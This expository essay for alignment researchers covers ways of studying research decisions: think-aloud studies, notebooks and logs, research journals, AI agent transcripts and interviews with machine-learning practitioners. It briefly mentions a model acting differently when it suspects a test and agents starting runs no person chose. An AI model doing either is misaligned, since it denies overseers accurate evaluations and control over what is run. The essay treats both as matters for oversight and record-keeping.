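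The fourth row is the most useful for judging such a study, because the least and most knowledgeable groups look the same. Undergraduates seldom caught a flaw in an imagined procedure because they didn't know the principles, and the sensory researchers seldom did because they could retrieve standard designs with the safeguards already built in. Counting how often somebody reasons aloud about pitfalls will therefore rank a middling researcher above an excellent one. Schunn and Anderson's *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* summarises the study as showing that both expert groups shared this kind of mental simulation, but the counts in Schraagen's report contradict that.

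Schraagen also tested whether people worked in order, from understanding the problem to choosing a type of study, filling in its details and guarding against error. Both expert groups did. The undergraduates' sequence could not be statistically distinguished from random moves, but they also said the least, and chance is hard to rule out with short transcripts. His published article, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (1993), reports that the design experts' solutions were considerably worse than those of people who knew the type of problem. Schunn and Anderson describe the design experts' solutions as logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons.

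Most groups had three or four people, so one unusual person could produce several of these differences. Some of the measures also overlap. Schraagen counted a mental simulation only when a design principle interrupted it, and separately counted switches between filling in a design and applying principles, so the two counts measure nearly the same thing. The problem asked for as detailed an answer as possible, which must have encouraged people to mix explanation with thinking.

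### A laboratory on a screen

The participants in Schraagen's study saw no results, so they had no chance to change their minds in response. Schunn and Anderson solved this with a simulated laboratory. They asked people to explain the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they spread out their practice. One theory held that memories attach to a context, which gradually changes, so spaced practice links a memory to more contexts. The other held that the mind adjusts how fast it forgets something to match how often it has needed it.

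Schunn and Anderson studied four psychologists who researched memory, six who researched social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates, whom they split into two groups at the median score on the mathematics part of a US college admissions test. Participants designed experiments in a computer program by choosing values for six variables, such as the spacing between repetitions, the delay before the test and the type of test. They predicted the score for every condition, and the program generated results from a formula roughly consistent with published research, with a little noise. It recorded every choice while the participants thought aloud for up to 40 minutes.

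| | Memory researchers (4) | Other psychologists (6) | Undergraduates, higher maths (14) | Undergraduates, lower maths (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments run | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Mentioned a theory while designing | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Broke general rules for choosing values (average rate) | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment with all scores near the top or the bottom | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
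| Drew correct conclusions about single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Judged a theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |

The undergraduates read simple effects almost as well as the psychologists, but they were worse at connecting the experiments to the question. Those who never mentioned the theories mostly varied the number of repetitions, the control at the top left of the screen, and then moved through the other controls roughly in reading order. One doubt about the think-aloud method is that a student might use the theories without talking about them, but the students who said nothing about theories also chose experiments that had little to do with them.

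Schunn and Anderson sorted 13 skills into general and specific before comparing the groups. They wrote each skill as an if-then rule and called it general if the rule did not depend on knowledge of memory research. The ten general skills included designing experiments to test the theories, keeping unvaried settings the same across experiments, ignoring small amounts of noise and using evidence to support conclusions. All the experts were about equally good at these and far ahead of the undergraduates. The three specific skills were knowing which variables are likely to interact, choosing useful values for this problem, and avoiding conditions that make everyone score very high or very low. The memory researchers were well ahead of everyone else on these, and the other psychologists did no better than the undergraduates.

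The rule "keep experiments simple" held only under some conditions. The memory researchers ran fewer, more complicated experiments because they could handle the complexity, while the other psychologists ran the simplest ones. A student who learned the rule by watching the social psychologists would have to unlearn it later.

The claim that these skills are general rests on two very small groups of experts, one of four people and one of six. Groups this small can differ a good deal without the difference reaching statistical significance, so finding no significant difference between them is weak evidence that they are equal. Schunn and Anderson relaxed their significance threshold to p < 0.2 partly for this reason. All ten experts were psychologists, and a chemist might also hold settings constant but not see why a ceiling on a memory test matters.

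The three-way comparison is worth copying in alignment research. Recordings of experienced alignment researchers alone can't show how much of what they do depends on special knowledge and how much any competent scientist would do. Also recording machine-learning researchers from another area and some students would help separate the two.

### Nanda's recording of himself

In November 2022, Neel Nanda made the closest thing alignment research has to a public think-aloud protocol. *Real-Time Research Recording* describes how he filmed himself working on a question about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer normally receives positional embeddings, which mark where each token (a word or part of a word) stands in the text. Nanda trained a very small transformer without these embeddings to predict the previous token, and found that a two-layer model could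 still learn token positions. He also published the code, and wanted viewers to see how long research takes and how often it goes wrong.

About 15 minutes of the recording went on loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's error during training. A viewer later named a probable cause. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the numbers in the model, and researchers often raise it gradually over the first updates, then hold it steady. The code for this takes the smaller of two numbers:

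min(step / 100, 1)

The viewer was fairly sure that Nanda had multiplied the learning rate by max(step / 100, 1). This multiplier stays at 1 for the first hundred steps and then keeps growing, so by step 1,000 the learning rate is ten times what he intended. Training seems to go well at first and then fails.

If the viewer was right, no interview could have uncovered the mistake, because Nanda hadn't noticed it. A week later he might have remembered only that training had been unstable. The recording and the code let somebody else see what he checked and what he passed over. They also show time that written accounts of research leave out, such as this quarter of an hour.

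The recording has faults as a protocol, though. Nanda chose a small, self-contained question because it would make a good example, and said he would not have published the recording if it had been too much of a mess. He was trying to teach an audience, so by Ericsson and Simon's theory much of his talk was explanation, which probably made him more orderly than usual. He was also the only participant, and nobody coded the recording. A viewer complained that he explained his own code but not the lines that an automatic coding assistant filled in. That gap will be wider for a researcher who hands whole tasks to a coding agent, so a recording of her work should include her instructions to the agent and note which of its changes she reads before accepting them.

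Viewers asked for more recordings of this kind. Nanda has also published a walkthrough of an interpretability paper with three of its authors, but it is closer to an interview about finished work. Nobody appears to have published a think-aloud study that gives alignment researchers a shared task and uses a second coder.

Recording researchers in pairs would avoid some of the awkwardness of talking alone, because two people at one screen have to talk anyway. Cancula, Planinšic and Etkina (2015), in *Analyzing patterns in experts' approaches to solving experimental problems*, observed three pairs of expert scientists and a pair of advanced undergraduates solving an optics problem. The students worked very differently from the experts at first but gradually came to resemble them. Because partners also explain themselves to each other, a pair's transcript is better evidence of how colleagues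 settle on an experiment than of how either would choose alone.

### A two-hour session with an alignment researcher

The session below combines a prepared case with the researcher's own work. Everyone in the study gets the same prepared case, so their answers can be compared. The case is modeled on the chess studies that Ericsson and Simon describe, in which Adriaan de Groot gave players positions from unfamiliar games and asked them to choose a move. The researcher's own work shows whether she behaves the same way when she cares about the result.

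| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Agree who will see the recording, close anything confidential, and start recording the screen, keyboard and voice |
| 10–20 | Read the instructions aloud, then practise with 24 × 36 and a short piece of broken code |
| 20–60 | Prepared case |
| 60–65 | Break |
| 65–100 | The researcher's own work |
| 100–120 | Play back selected moments and ask about them |

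The observer could read out something like this:

> "Please work the way you normally would, and say whatever goes through your mind as it comes. You don't need to explain it or make it sound sensible. Pretend I'm not here. If you go quiet for a while, I'll just say 'keep talking'."

The prepared case could be the chart of deleted logs, with the code and all 200 transcripts in a folder. The study team runs a dozen possible follow-ups beforehand so that the researcher doesn't have to wait for jobs, and shows how many hours each one takes. The researcher picks one, sees the saved result and carries on, much as Schunn and Anderson's participants did. If she asks for a run that isn't on the list, the observer says it isn't available and writes down the request, because such requests may be the most interesting data from the session.

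If the task comes from the researcher's own work, it should be chosen by a rule, such as "the last job that finished before today, whatever it showed." Otherwise she will bring a tidy one, as Nanda did. She also should not have decided yet what to do about it.

When the researcher falls silent, the observer waits about 15 seconds before prompting. A long silence often means that the problem has become difficult, so the observer should note the time and what was on the screen. In the last 20 minutes, the observer replays those silences, along with two or three apparent decision points, and asks "What do you remember thinking here?" Reports about a specific moment, made straight afterwards, are more dependable than answers to "How do you usually decide?" The observer leaves questions about reasons until last and labels the answers, so that nobody later codes them as things the researcher said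 while working.

Having some researchers do the prepared case in silence would help show whether thinking aloud changes which follow-ups they pick. A small comparison will detect only large effects. If eight of ten people who thought aloud began by reading transcripts, but only three of ten who worked silently did, a standard exact test would give p = 0.07.

The coding takes far longer than the session. Schraagen's design experts produced 66 statements in 13 minutes, about five a minute. At that rate, the 75 minutes of recorded work would yield nearly 400 statements per researcher to code. Both coders have to know enough about training runs to tell decisions from incidental remarks.

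## Reconstructing decisions from notebooks, diaries and logs

Most research decisions happen when nobody is recording. Sometimes all that remains is what the researcher wrote down at the time. Historians of science rebuild a scientist's reasoning from such material, and a few psychologists have used their reconstructions to test theories of discovery. The work usually goes like this:

1. Put every dated item in order, including the failures and the days with no entry.
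2. For each experiment, work out what question would have made it worth doing, given what the scientist knew that day.
3. Mark the places where the work departs from its plan or its usual pattern, because these are the likely decision points.
4. Check the result against letters, other people's papers and, if the scientist is alive, an interview.

### Why Krebs tried ornithine

In 1932 the biochemist Hans Krebs worked out how the liver makes urea, the compound that carries surplus nitrogen out of the body. He put thin slices of liver in a solution, added various substances and measured how fast urea formed. The slices could make urea from ammonia and carbon dioxide, but adding the amino acid ornithine greatly sped this up. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *Sir Hans Adolf Krebs*, one molecule of ornithine could help form about 20 molecules of urea, so the reaction was not using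 it up. Krebs showed that ornithine turns into citrulline and then arginine, which splits into urea and ornithine again, and this was the first metabolic cycle anyone had demonstrated.

The historian Frederic Holmes wanted to know why Hans Krebs had tried ornithine in his urea experiments. For his biography, *Hans Krebs*, Holmes had the key laboratory notebooks and five years of interviews. His 1995 talk, *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography*, explains how he used them. In 1978 Krebs recovered the notebook for these experiments from the widow of the assistant who had done many of them, and he and Holmes went through it together. Krebs said he had been testing all sorts of substances "without any too specific ideas", and ornithine happened to be one of them.

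Krebs's notebook entries did not quite fit the idea that he had tested a wide variety of substances. He had concentrated on a few, mostly common amino acids, under varied conditions. Just before ornithine he was testing substances from carbohydrate metabolism, so he seemed to be moving away from amino acids. The notebook named the supplier, and Holmes found from the company's 1932 catalogue that ornithine was one of its most expensive amino acids. Krebs had a very tight budget and had not yet tried many of the cheaper ones.

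Holmes suggested that Krebs had a reason for testing ornithine. Krebs had once told him that he briefly wondered whether one of urea's two nitrogen atoms came from ammonia and the other directly from an amino acid. Ornithine has a second nitrogen group, which might have supplied that other atom. Krebs read this suggestion, thought about it "again and again" and still disagreed. Holmes eventually left the question open, because Krebs could have had a small sample of ornithine on hand for some reason that everyone had forgotten.

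The notebook cast some doubt on Krebs's account of what he did, but it could not be used to check his account of why he did it. He kept letters, drafts and notebooks all his life, but The National Archives' *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir Hans Adolf Krebs* quotes him as saying that he kept no diary except on special occasions.

The catalogue is the part of the method most worth copying. The resources someone committed to an option are evidence of how much they expected from it. An alignment researcher who spent a tenth of the month's computing budget on one run probably had a reason, even if the log doesn't record it.

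### Two bands or three

A record can conflict with a vivid memory without being enough to correct it. Holmes also studied the 1957 experiment in which Matthew Meselson and Frank Stahl found strong evidence of how DNA copies itself. They grew bacteria on heavy nitrogen, switched them to ordinary nitrogen, and spun the DNA in a salt solution, where molecules of different density collect in separate bands. They later wrote that their second and third attempts worked so well that they renumbered them 1 and 2.

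In 1987 Meselson told Holmes about the real first attempt. Against Stahl's advice, he had switched some bacteria from heavy to light and others from light to heavy in the same experiment, and he mixed up the tubes. He could tell because the film had three sharp bands. Their sharpness convinced him the method would work, and he ran yelling across the street to a party.

The original notebook has disappeared, but in 1992 Meselson found the centrifuge log and the films. The log confirmed that there had been an earlier attempt, and its notation was consistent with a switch in either direction. None of the films from that attempt had three bands, but somebody, apparently Meselson, had sketched three in the margin of one log entry. Holmes proposed that the sketch showed the bands Meselson expected and that he then saw only two, but Meselson's objections persuaded Holmes that this was wrong. The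 two later spent more than three hours with all the documents and could not settle the question.

A reader of that log can't tell whether the sketch is a prediction or a result. Modern research notes have the same problem. A line that reads "negated statements: 90%" could be a target, a guess or a measurement. Writing "expected" or "got" in front of it would take a second and show whether the number was measured.

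Holmes still thought that scientists' memories were mostly accurate when he could check them, but he became less confident after a colleague interviewed him about his own career. He could recall very little beyond a few well-practised stories, and he could not place any event in one whole year of graduate school. When the colleague suggested a plausible reason why he had chosen one of his early subjects, he didn't know whether to accept it. An interviewer who arrives with a plausible reconstruction could easily get a researcher to agree to it.

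### A program that drops everything for a surprise

Holmes's history gave Herbert Simon, one of the psychologists behind the theory of thinking aloud, and Deepak Kulkarni the material for a computer program called KEKADA. They presented it in 1988 in *The processes of scientific discovery*. Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, describe how it works:

1. The program starts from a surprising result and lists hypotheses about it.
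2. It picks one hypothesis and proposes experiments to test it.
3. It sets an expected result for each experiment, such as urea forming at a rate between 2 and 10.
4. The user types in the actual result.
5. If the result falls outside the expected range, at 20 for instance, the program drops its plan and starts again from the new surprise. Otherwise it adjusts its confidence in the hypothesis and carries on.

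In one run, KEKADA started from the surprising result that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney tissue. Changing the conditions did not magnify the effect, but the program then found that other amino acids also produced ammonia. When glutamic acid yielded less of one product than predicted, the program stopped its survey and tried an inhibitor, arsenite. It predicted that ammonia production would stay the same, but production rose. Following up this second surprise, it found that glutamic acid combines with ammonia to form glutamine, as Krebs had discovered in 1933.

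KEKADA had 43 rules, of which 28 did not depend on any particular field. It rediscovered the urea cycle, the structure of ethanol, and electromagnetic induction between coils.

These successes show that the rules are sufficient. Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, claimed only "a possible explanation" for the human discoveries. Different rules might reach the same results. Kulkarni and Simon also took the strategies from records of scientists at work, so some resemblance to Krebs was to be expected. The user had to supply the program's first surprise, and its designers concluded that it would not make a good experimental scientist, partly because real ones used many more rules. The program also can't settle Holmes's question, because even if its rules supply a reason for testing ornithine, Krebs may have had a different reason or none.

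Simon preferred to test theories of discovery on past discoveries, because scientists who have read a theory may start to behave as it predicts. For the same reason, an alignment lab's logs from before its staff heard about a study are better evidence than its later logs.

A lab could also borrow KEKADA's third step by adding a column to its run list for the score the researcher expects. A reader could then find every surprise and check whether the plan changed the next day.

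### Faraday's diary

Michael Faraday's laboratory diary, which covers about four decades, is the other classic source. The psychologist Ryan Tweney used it to trace how Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction. He argued that Faraday first looked for results that supported an idea and set failures aside, then tried harder to refute the idea once it was better developed. The diary is good evidence of the order in which Faraday did these things, but not of his motives. He may have ignored a failure because he liked his idea, or because he had good reason to think the apparatus was too weak.

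The historian David Gooding repeated some of Faraday's experiments from 1821 to find out what Faraday did between diary entries. Repeating an experiment reveals steps that the diary omits and details that only someone handling the wires would notice, but it can't show that Faraday made the same false starts as Gooding. Alignment researchers can often repeat an old experiment much more exactly than Gooding could, if somebody kept the code, data and model version.

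### What an alignment project leaves behind

| Record | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Run tracker (software that saves the settings and scores of each experiment) | Start time, settings and score, including failed runs unless someone deletes them | Why the researcher started the run, and what he read afterwards |
| Code history | Each saved change, with a date and a short note | Changes he tried and undid between saves. Some teams also merge many small changes into one tidy one |
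| Chat threads | Doubts, objections and sometimes options turned down | Conversations in person, and messages that the company deletes on a schedule |
| Planning documents | What the team meant to do | Earlier versions, if people overwrite them |

Suppose a historian had only the files from the invented probe project, in which a probe scored 94% on its original statements and 58% on statements about cities. The plan lists a test on cities and then one on a third subject.

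| When | Record | Entry | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 11:10 | Run tracker | City statements, 58% | The planned test fails |
| Monday 13:00 to Tuesday 18:20 | Run tracker | 31 runs at other layers, best score 59% | Not in the plan. He suspects that he chose the wrong layer |
| Wednesday 09:40 | Code history | "score neg separately" | He now suspects the statements that contain "not" |
| Wednesday 09:55 | Chat | "26 on the negated ones!!" | His suspicion was right |

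The most important decision falls between Tuesday evening and Wednesday morning, a period with no entries. The researcher may have read through the probe's wrong answers on Tuesday night, since opening a file often leaves no record, or he may have talked to someone on the way out. An interviewer who has the timeline can ask about those 15 hours, which is much easier to answer than "how did you work out what was wrong?"

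Records are least useful for identifying options that nobody tried. A few of these options leave accidental traces, such as a settings file with no matching run, a "to do" comment in the code, or a message that begins "we could also". Otherwise, a missing experiment might mean that the researcher never thought of it, considered it hopeless, or ran it on a colleague's machine. Only the researcher can say which, and they may not remember.

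### Thomas Kwa's journal

A diary can contain some of what logs leave out. In November 2023 Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, began publishing notes on his work every few days, hoping to get feedback and to save others from repeating his mistakes. *Thomas Kwa's research journal* starts with six projects in progress.

In the first entry, on 13 November, he describes training a mask, which switches parts of a network on or off, to make the Go program KataGo choose almost the worst possible move. He hoped to learn how the program plans. The early scores were promising, but he was "a bit suspicious" that the masked program was doing something trivial, so he looked at the moves. It was just playing in one of two corners. He had spent about 14 days on this and wished he had checked earlier. He decided that the project could continue if he added a rule against moves near the edge, but set it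 aside to work on something else.

A historian with only a run tracker would see a good score followed by no further runs, and might conclude that the project had succeeded or that Kwa had lost interest. The journal also contains a checkable forecast. Kwa estimated that the basic code for his next project would take two days, and he finished it two days later.

That project developed a method for finding circuits, the small parts of a model that carry out a task. Kwa tested it on a toy model with a known circuit of 11 connections, and the method found a circuit with only two connections that did almost as well. He suspected a bug and wrote more and more tests, but the result was correct. The method checks a circuit by replacing activity outside it with activity from another input. One component gave the same output on every valid input, so replacing its activity changed nothing, and the method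 could leave out the connections that led to it. Kwa's suspicion was wrong here, though it had been right about KataGo, and in both cases a suspiciously good score had a trivial explanation.

The journal records less about how he chose a research direction. On 20 November he imagined a table comparing research directions by chance of success, relevance to future models and impact, but he said he lacked an up-to-date list of what everyone was doing. On 25 November he judged that work on circuits was likely to be useful because it had several applications, including removing dangerous abilities from a model. Three days later he found a paper that already did over half of what he eventually wanted from circuits. He also talked to another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, and came away thinking that anyone who wants to remove abilities should perhaps work on that directly. He wrote that he would have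 to choose. The next entry, a week later, is about the 11 connections. He had carried on with circuits, but the journal has no entry about the choice.

A public journal has other limits. Kwa knew that collaborators and strangers would read the journal, and one collaborator added a question to it. People who keep public journals also tend to be learners. Shoshannah Tekofsky's *Research Journals* are weekly notes from six months of studying AI safety, and in *TT Self Study Journal # 4*, TristanTrim (2025) uses his journal to remember links and manage his focus. A lab that wants to know how its senior people make decisions would probably have to ask them to keep a private journal.

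### Instructions to AI agents

Alignment researchers increasingly hand coding and running experiments to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and save a transcript. These transcripts record some decisions that researchers used to make without writing anything down. In the invented case of the deleted logs, the older researcher found the cut-off instructions by scrolling through five transcripts, which left almost no trace. If he had instead typed "print the last 20 lines of each monitored prompt before you rerun anything" to an agent, the record would show what he suspected and that he suspected it before he had the answer.

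These transcripts also contain rejected options, which are rare in other records. If an agent proposes three experiments and the researcher chooses one, the other two remain in the transcript, but the researcher might never have thought of them. Coders should treat these options like those an interviewer suggests, and record who named each one first.

Approvals of an agent's changes are poor evidence of a researcher's judgment. A researcher who accepts a change to 40 files after four seconds has not read it, and a ten-minute delay may only mean that the researcher was away. Some researchers let the agent proceed without asking for approval. Refusals and corrections are more useful, because the researcher must have noticed something. An interviewer could collect 20 of them from one month and ask the researcher what was wrong in each case.

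If an AI agent writes that the score fell "because of the new data split" and the researcher repeats this in a meeting, a historian may mistake it for her own judgment. Agents may also start runs that no person chose, so a run tracker should record who or what started each one. The researcher still does some of her thinking before she types anything, and the log misses it. By Ericsson and Simon's theory, writing an instruction for a reader is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud, so the instruction will probably look tidier than the thought behind it.

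### Rules inferred from tutors' replies

All of these reconstructions require a person to read the records closely, which takes a long time. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a language model could do this reading. They used 700 real online conversations in which a child makes a maths mistake. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given.

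Wang and colleagues had earlier interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and turned the results into a three-step framework. The tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it, each from a list of options. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced eight steps, such as "Acknowledge the Student's Effort" and "Ask Probing Questions". For comparison, they also had it write steps without seeing any conversations, and write exactly three steps after seeing them.

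In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to respond to mistakes in 122 new conversations. GPT-4o then scored the replies from 0 to 10 on usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the team averaged the three scores. In the second experiment, people who had never tutored mathematics each read one set of guidance or none and responded to five mistakes. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people. The team measured how far the novices' scores for usefulness and caring fell short of the experts'.

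| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Three-step framework from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, no conversations seen | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, any number | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-form steps beat the interview framework by 0.246 points in the first experiment and reduced the novices' gap by a further 0.517 points in the second. Both differences were statistically significant. The negative gap in the last row means the novices scored slightly above the experts on average, but the uncertainty interval runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the result doesn't show that the two groups were equally good.

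Most of the gain was in caring. In the first experiment, the free-form steps added 0.448 points for caring, 0.119 for sounding human and 0.170 for usefulness, though the gain in usefulness just missed significance. Among novices, the gap in caring shrank by 0.818 points, while the difference in usefulness was not significant. The step about acknowledging effort is easy to follow, and about 60% of the replies from novices who had read it opened with something like "Good try". In the interview framework, encouragement is one of many items.

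The results don't show that experts know more than they can tell, although Cho and colleagues take them as support for Polanyi's view that they do. Any tutor could say "Start by praising the attempt", so it is unwritten knowledge at most. The interviews may have missed it, or the earlier team may have lost it when they condensed four people's answers into a menu. Eight instructions are also easier to follow than three menus, wherever the instructions come from.

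It is also unclear whether the model learned much from the experts. Generic advice on correcting students, taken from two university teaching websites, scored about as well overall as the free-form steps, though the free-form steps scored higher on usefulness. When the team repeated the first experiment with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the free-form steps again beat the interview framework but were not significantly better than steps those models wrote without seeing any conversations.

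The scoring is also open to question because GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies in the first experiment and graded everything, although a different model, Grok 4 Fast, gave similar results as grader. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings matched GPT-4o's fairly well overall (a correlation of 0.71) and for caring (0.79), but less well for usefulness (0.54). The study did not measure whether any child learned more.

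### Would this work for research choices?

Tutoring suits the method unusually well because the last four messages were meant to contain what a tutor needs to know, and the team dropped the 158 test conversations in which they didn't. A researcher's choice of experiment, by contrast, may depend on months of earlier work, a remark over lunch or the price of computing time. The tutoring data also contained a novice's and an expert's answer to the same mistake, so the difference between them was available to a model. Project logs contain only one person's choice in each situation, with no student's choice to compare it with.

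Small, frequent choices are the most promising to reconstruct. A lab might have hundreds of cases in which someone saw a score and acted within the hour, such as by reading outputs, rerunning with a different seed or changing the prompt, but perhaps only a dozen of someone dropping a project. To add the missing comparison between students and experienced researchers, a lab could give both groups the same 30 situations, frozen at the point of decision, and ask each person for the next step.

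Rules that a language model infers from research logs are hard to grade. A model asked which experiment is better may favor the one that sounds more careful. It would be safer to test whether the rules predict what experienced researchers did in cases the model hasn't seen. The study would need to compare them with rules the model wrote without any logs, because a model trained on a lot of research advice can produce a reasonable list without them. Even rules that predict well would describe the researchers' habits, including the bad ones.

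Language models could also question researchers about their decisions. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that questions employees in turn to learn what a company's data tables mean. In 864 simulations it recovered the full description 94.9% of the time, sometimes without reaching the one specialist who knew everything. But language models also played the employees, and each could state the facts it had been given. Real researchers have forgotten some of their reasons and never put others into words. An agent that has read the run tracker could still ask about a 15-hour gap the next morning, when the researcher has a fair chance of remembering the reason for it.

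## What interviews and observation show about machine-learning practitioners

Researchers have often interviewed people who build machine-learning models to find out what tools would help them, so they asked about workflows and complaints. A few researchers watched people debug a model or went through one of the interviewee's own papers with them, and learned more about individual decisions and the cues behind them.

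### Workflows and complaints

Patel, Fogarty and colleagues interviewed 11 researchers who had applied machine learning to problems in human-computer interaction, and studied ten people who spent five hours applying it to a realistic problem (*Investigating Statistical Machine Learning As A Tool For Software Development*, 2008). One difficulty they reported was pursuing the work as an iterative, exploratory process. Similarly, Hill and colleagues found in 2016 that AI developers often struggled to establish a repeatable process, according to *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (2021).

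Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who keep models running in products, from chatbots to autonomous vehicles. The engineers repeat a cycle of collecting and labeling data, running experiments, evaluating the model in stages as they release it, and watching for drops in performance. The team thought success depended on velocity, validation and versioning. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) wrote up the same interviews again in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* and replaced validation with visibility. Either word may be a fair summary, but a theme this broad is hard to check against a particular interview passage.

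Spending more time with people does not necessarily show a researcher how they make decisions. In *Sensemaking Practices in the Everyday Work of AI/ML Software Engineering*, Wolf and Paine (2020) drew on several years of fieldwork at a large technology company. They emphasise the many ways developers make sense of algorithms and methods, which is useful background for an interviewer but does not explain any particular choice.

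### Explaining a failing model

Practitioners still do much of their debugging with simple tools. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), they describe using print statements, structured logs and small tests, and many inspect failures by hand. One had written scripts that put the details of every failure into a table. The paper treats this as a fact about tools, but it also bears on judgment. The engineer must have decided which details were worth recording, so the table's columns are a written list of cues, and an interviewer could ask why each one is there.

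Another participant preferred to ask ChatGPT for code to investigate a problem. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) describes a study of this way of working, in which eight students who were not machine-learning experts thought aloud while debugging a faulty script with ChatGPT in 60-minute sessions. Recordings like these capture individual decisions, but the analyst has to work out whether the student or ChatGPT first suggested each explanation.

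Some explanations never become explicit hypotheses. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners about the assumptions in their work. They found that confusion over assumptions arose mainly because practitioners construct them independently, handle them reactively and reflectively, and record them vaguely. The study describes habits rather than particular cases, but it suggests that an interviewer should ask what the researcher was taking for granted at each decision point, because the notes probably won't include it.

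The most detailed of these studies is *From Attribution to Action* (2026), by Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues. They asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers to debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in think-aloud sessions of about 40 minutes. In the first task, the model followed writing on an image instead of what the image showed, for example labelling a banana as a zebra. In the second, the model predicted lower-status jobs when a woman replaced a man in the picture.

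The software used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into components, and ranked them by how much each contributed to the answer. Participants could at first only look at the components. Then they got a slider for each one, which changed its activity a according to

a′ = a(1 + m)

where m runs from −1 (switched off) to 1 (doubled). Changing a model's internal activity like this is called activation steering. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they made Claude Sonnet 4.5 act less as if it were being tested.

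| What participants did | Out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Looked through example images and descriptions for a suspicious component | 7 |
| Stated a cause before moving a slider | 6 |
| Switched off a suspect component | 7 |
| Turned up a component that should have counted for more | 2 |
| Moved sliders without a hypothesis | 2 |
| Acknowledged, unprompted, limits to their causal claims | 5 |

One participant predicted that reducing a certain concept's influence would change the model's answer to "CEO", and it did. Another needed four attempts to correct the error caused by the writing, and never recognised that the writing was the problem. Klahr and Dunbar's subjects, who had to figure out an unfamiliar device, split the same way. Some started from an explanation, while others found one, or at least a fix, by trying things.

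These results are less informative about how people debug difficult failures. All eight participants corrected both errors, so there are no unsuccessful attempts to compare with the successful ones. The causes were also visible in the pictures. Seven participants switched components off, but Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the software may have encouraged this by listing the components that contributed most to the wrong answer first. Seven out of eight is also compatible with a true share anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%.

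The interviewers also asked about confidence, trust and strategy after each half of a task. Explaining a strategy can make people more methodical, so the questions may have caused some of the orderly hypothesis testing in the second half. Most participants also misunderstood the tool they were reasoning with. Only one knew that the slider multiplied a component's activity, and four thought it adjusted the model's weights.

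The study contains little about how people drop a hypothesis. Participants needed an average of 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so they had a chance to practise before the second. Someone who needed three attempts had presumably given up or revised two ideas. The counts don't show what those ideas were, or what on the screen led the person to drop or change them, though the recordings might.

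### Choosing what to run next

Interviewers have seldom asked practitioners why they ran one experiment rather than another. In the steering study, four participants started with the top-ranked component and worked down. When software sorts the options, a practitioner may simply test them in the order listed, and an observer could mistake the software's order for the practitioner's judgment.

*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) presents rules that predict the next decision in a project from the earlier ones. If a project has data but no measurement, the rules predict that the researchers will next define how to score the outcome, which the paper calls the most reliable transition. If there are data and a measurement but no core method, the rules predict that they will introduce one. If there is only a method and it looks provisional, they will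 probably refine it or add the next stage.

These rules are a coarse coding scheme that describes the order in which a project acquires its parts. In the invented probe project, the researcher had his statements, accuracy score and probe before anything went wrong. Between Monday and Wednesday he changed his mind about why the probe failed on the cities, but the project's coding stayed the same. Someone studying research judgment could use the rules as a baseline to see what an expert's account adds to predictions that anyone could make from the project's outline.

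### Judging an evaluation

Practitioners are wary of overall scores. Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 of them for an hour each before designing *Zeno*, a tool for testing models. All 18 worked on improving scores such as accuracy, and they also tried their models on real uses. Eleven made up inputs to look for failures, and ten built test sets to find out how common a suspected failure was. One of those ten kept sets of text containing common typos and checked the model's output on them before every release.

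Cabrera and colleagues also report that eight of the 18 did not test specific behaviours, though all eight wanted to do more detailed testing. This seems to conflict with the claim that everyone evaluated real uses, unless trying a few examples doesn't count as testing. A study of alignment researchers would face the same problem if a participant said "I read the transcripts", which could mean five transcripts or 200.

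Some answers describe nearly all of a decision, including the cue, the options and the reason. The chief technology officer of a speech-training company chose a transcription service by running the team's own recordings through several of them. The team later switched from Google to Amazon because Google's service stopped detecting filler words such as "um" after an update, and their product needed them. Cabrera and colleagues use this example to show that teams need to track how models change. An interviewer using the critical decision method would also have asked who noticed that the "um"s were missing, and how.

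Another interviewee's test collection grew so large that the team found it very hard to make progress when it allowed fewer than five failures. An alignment team with a long list of behavioural tests may have the same problem. Someone then has to decide which failures to tolerate, and an interviewer could usefully ask deepening questions about that decision.

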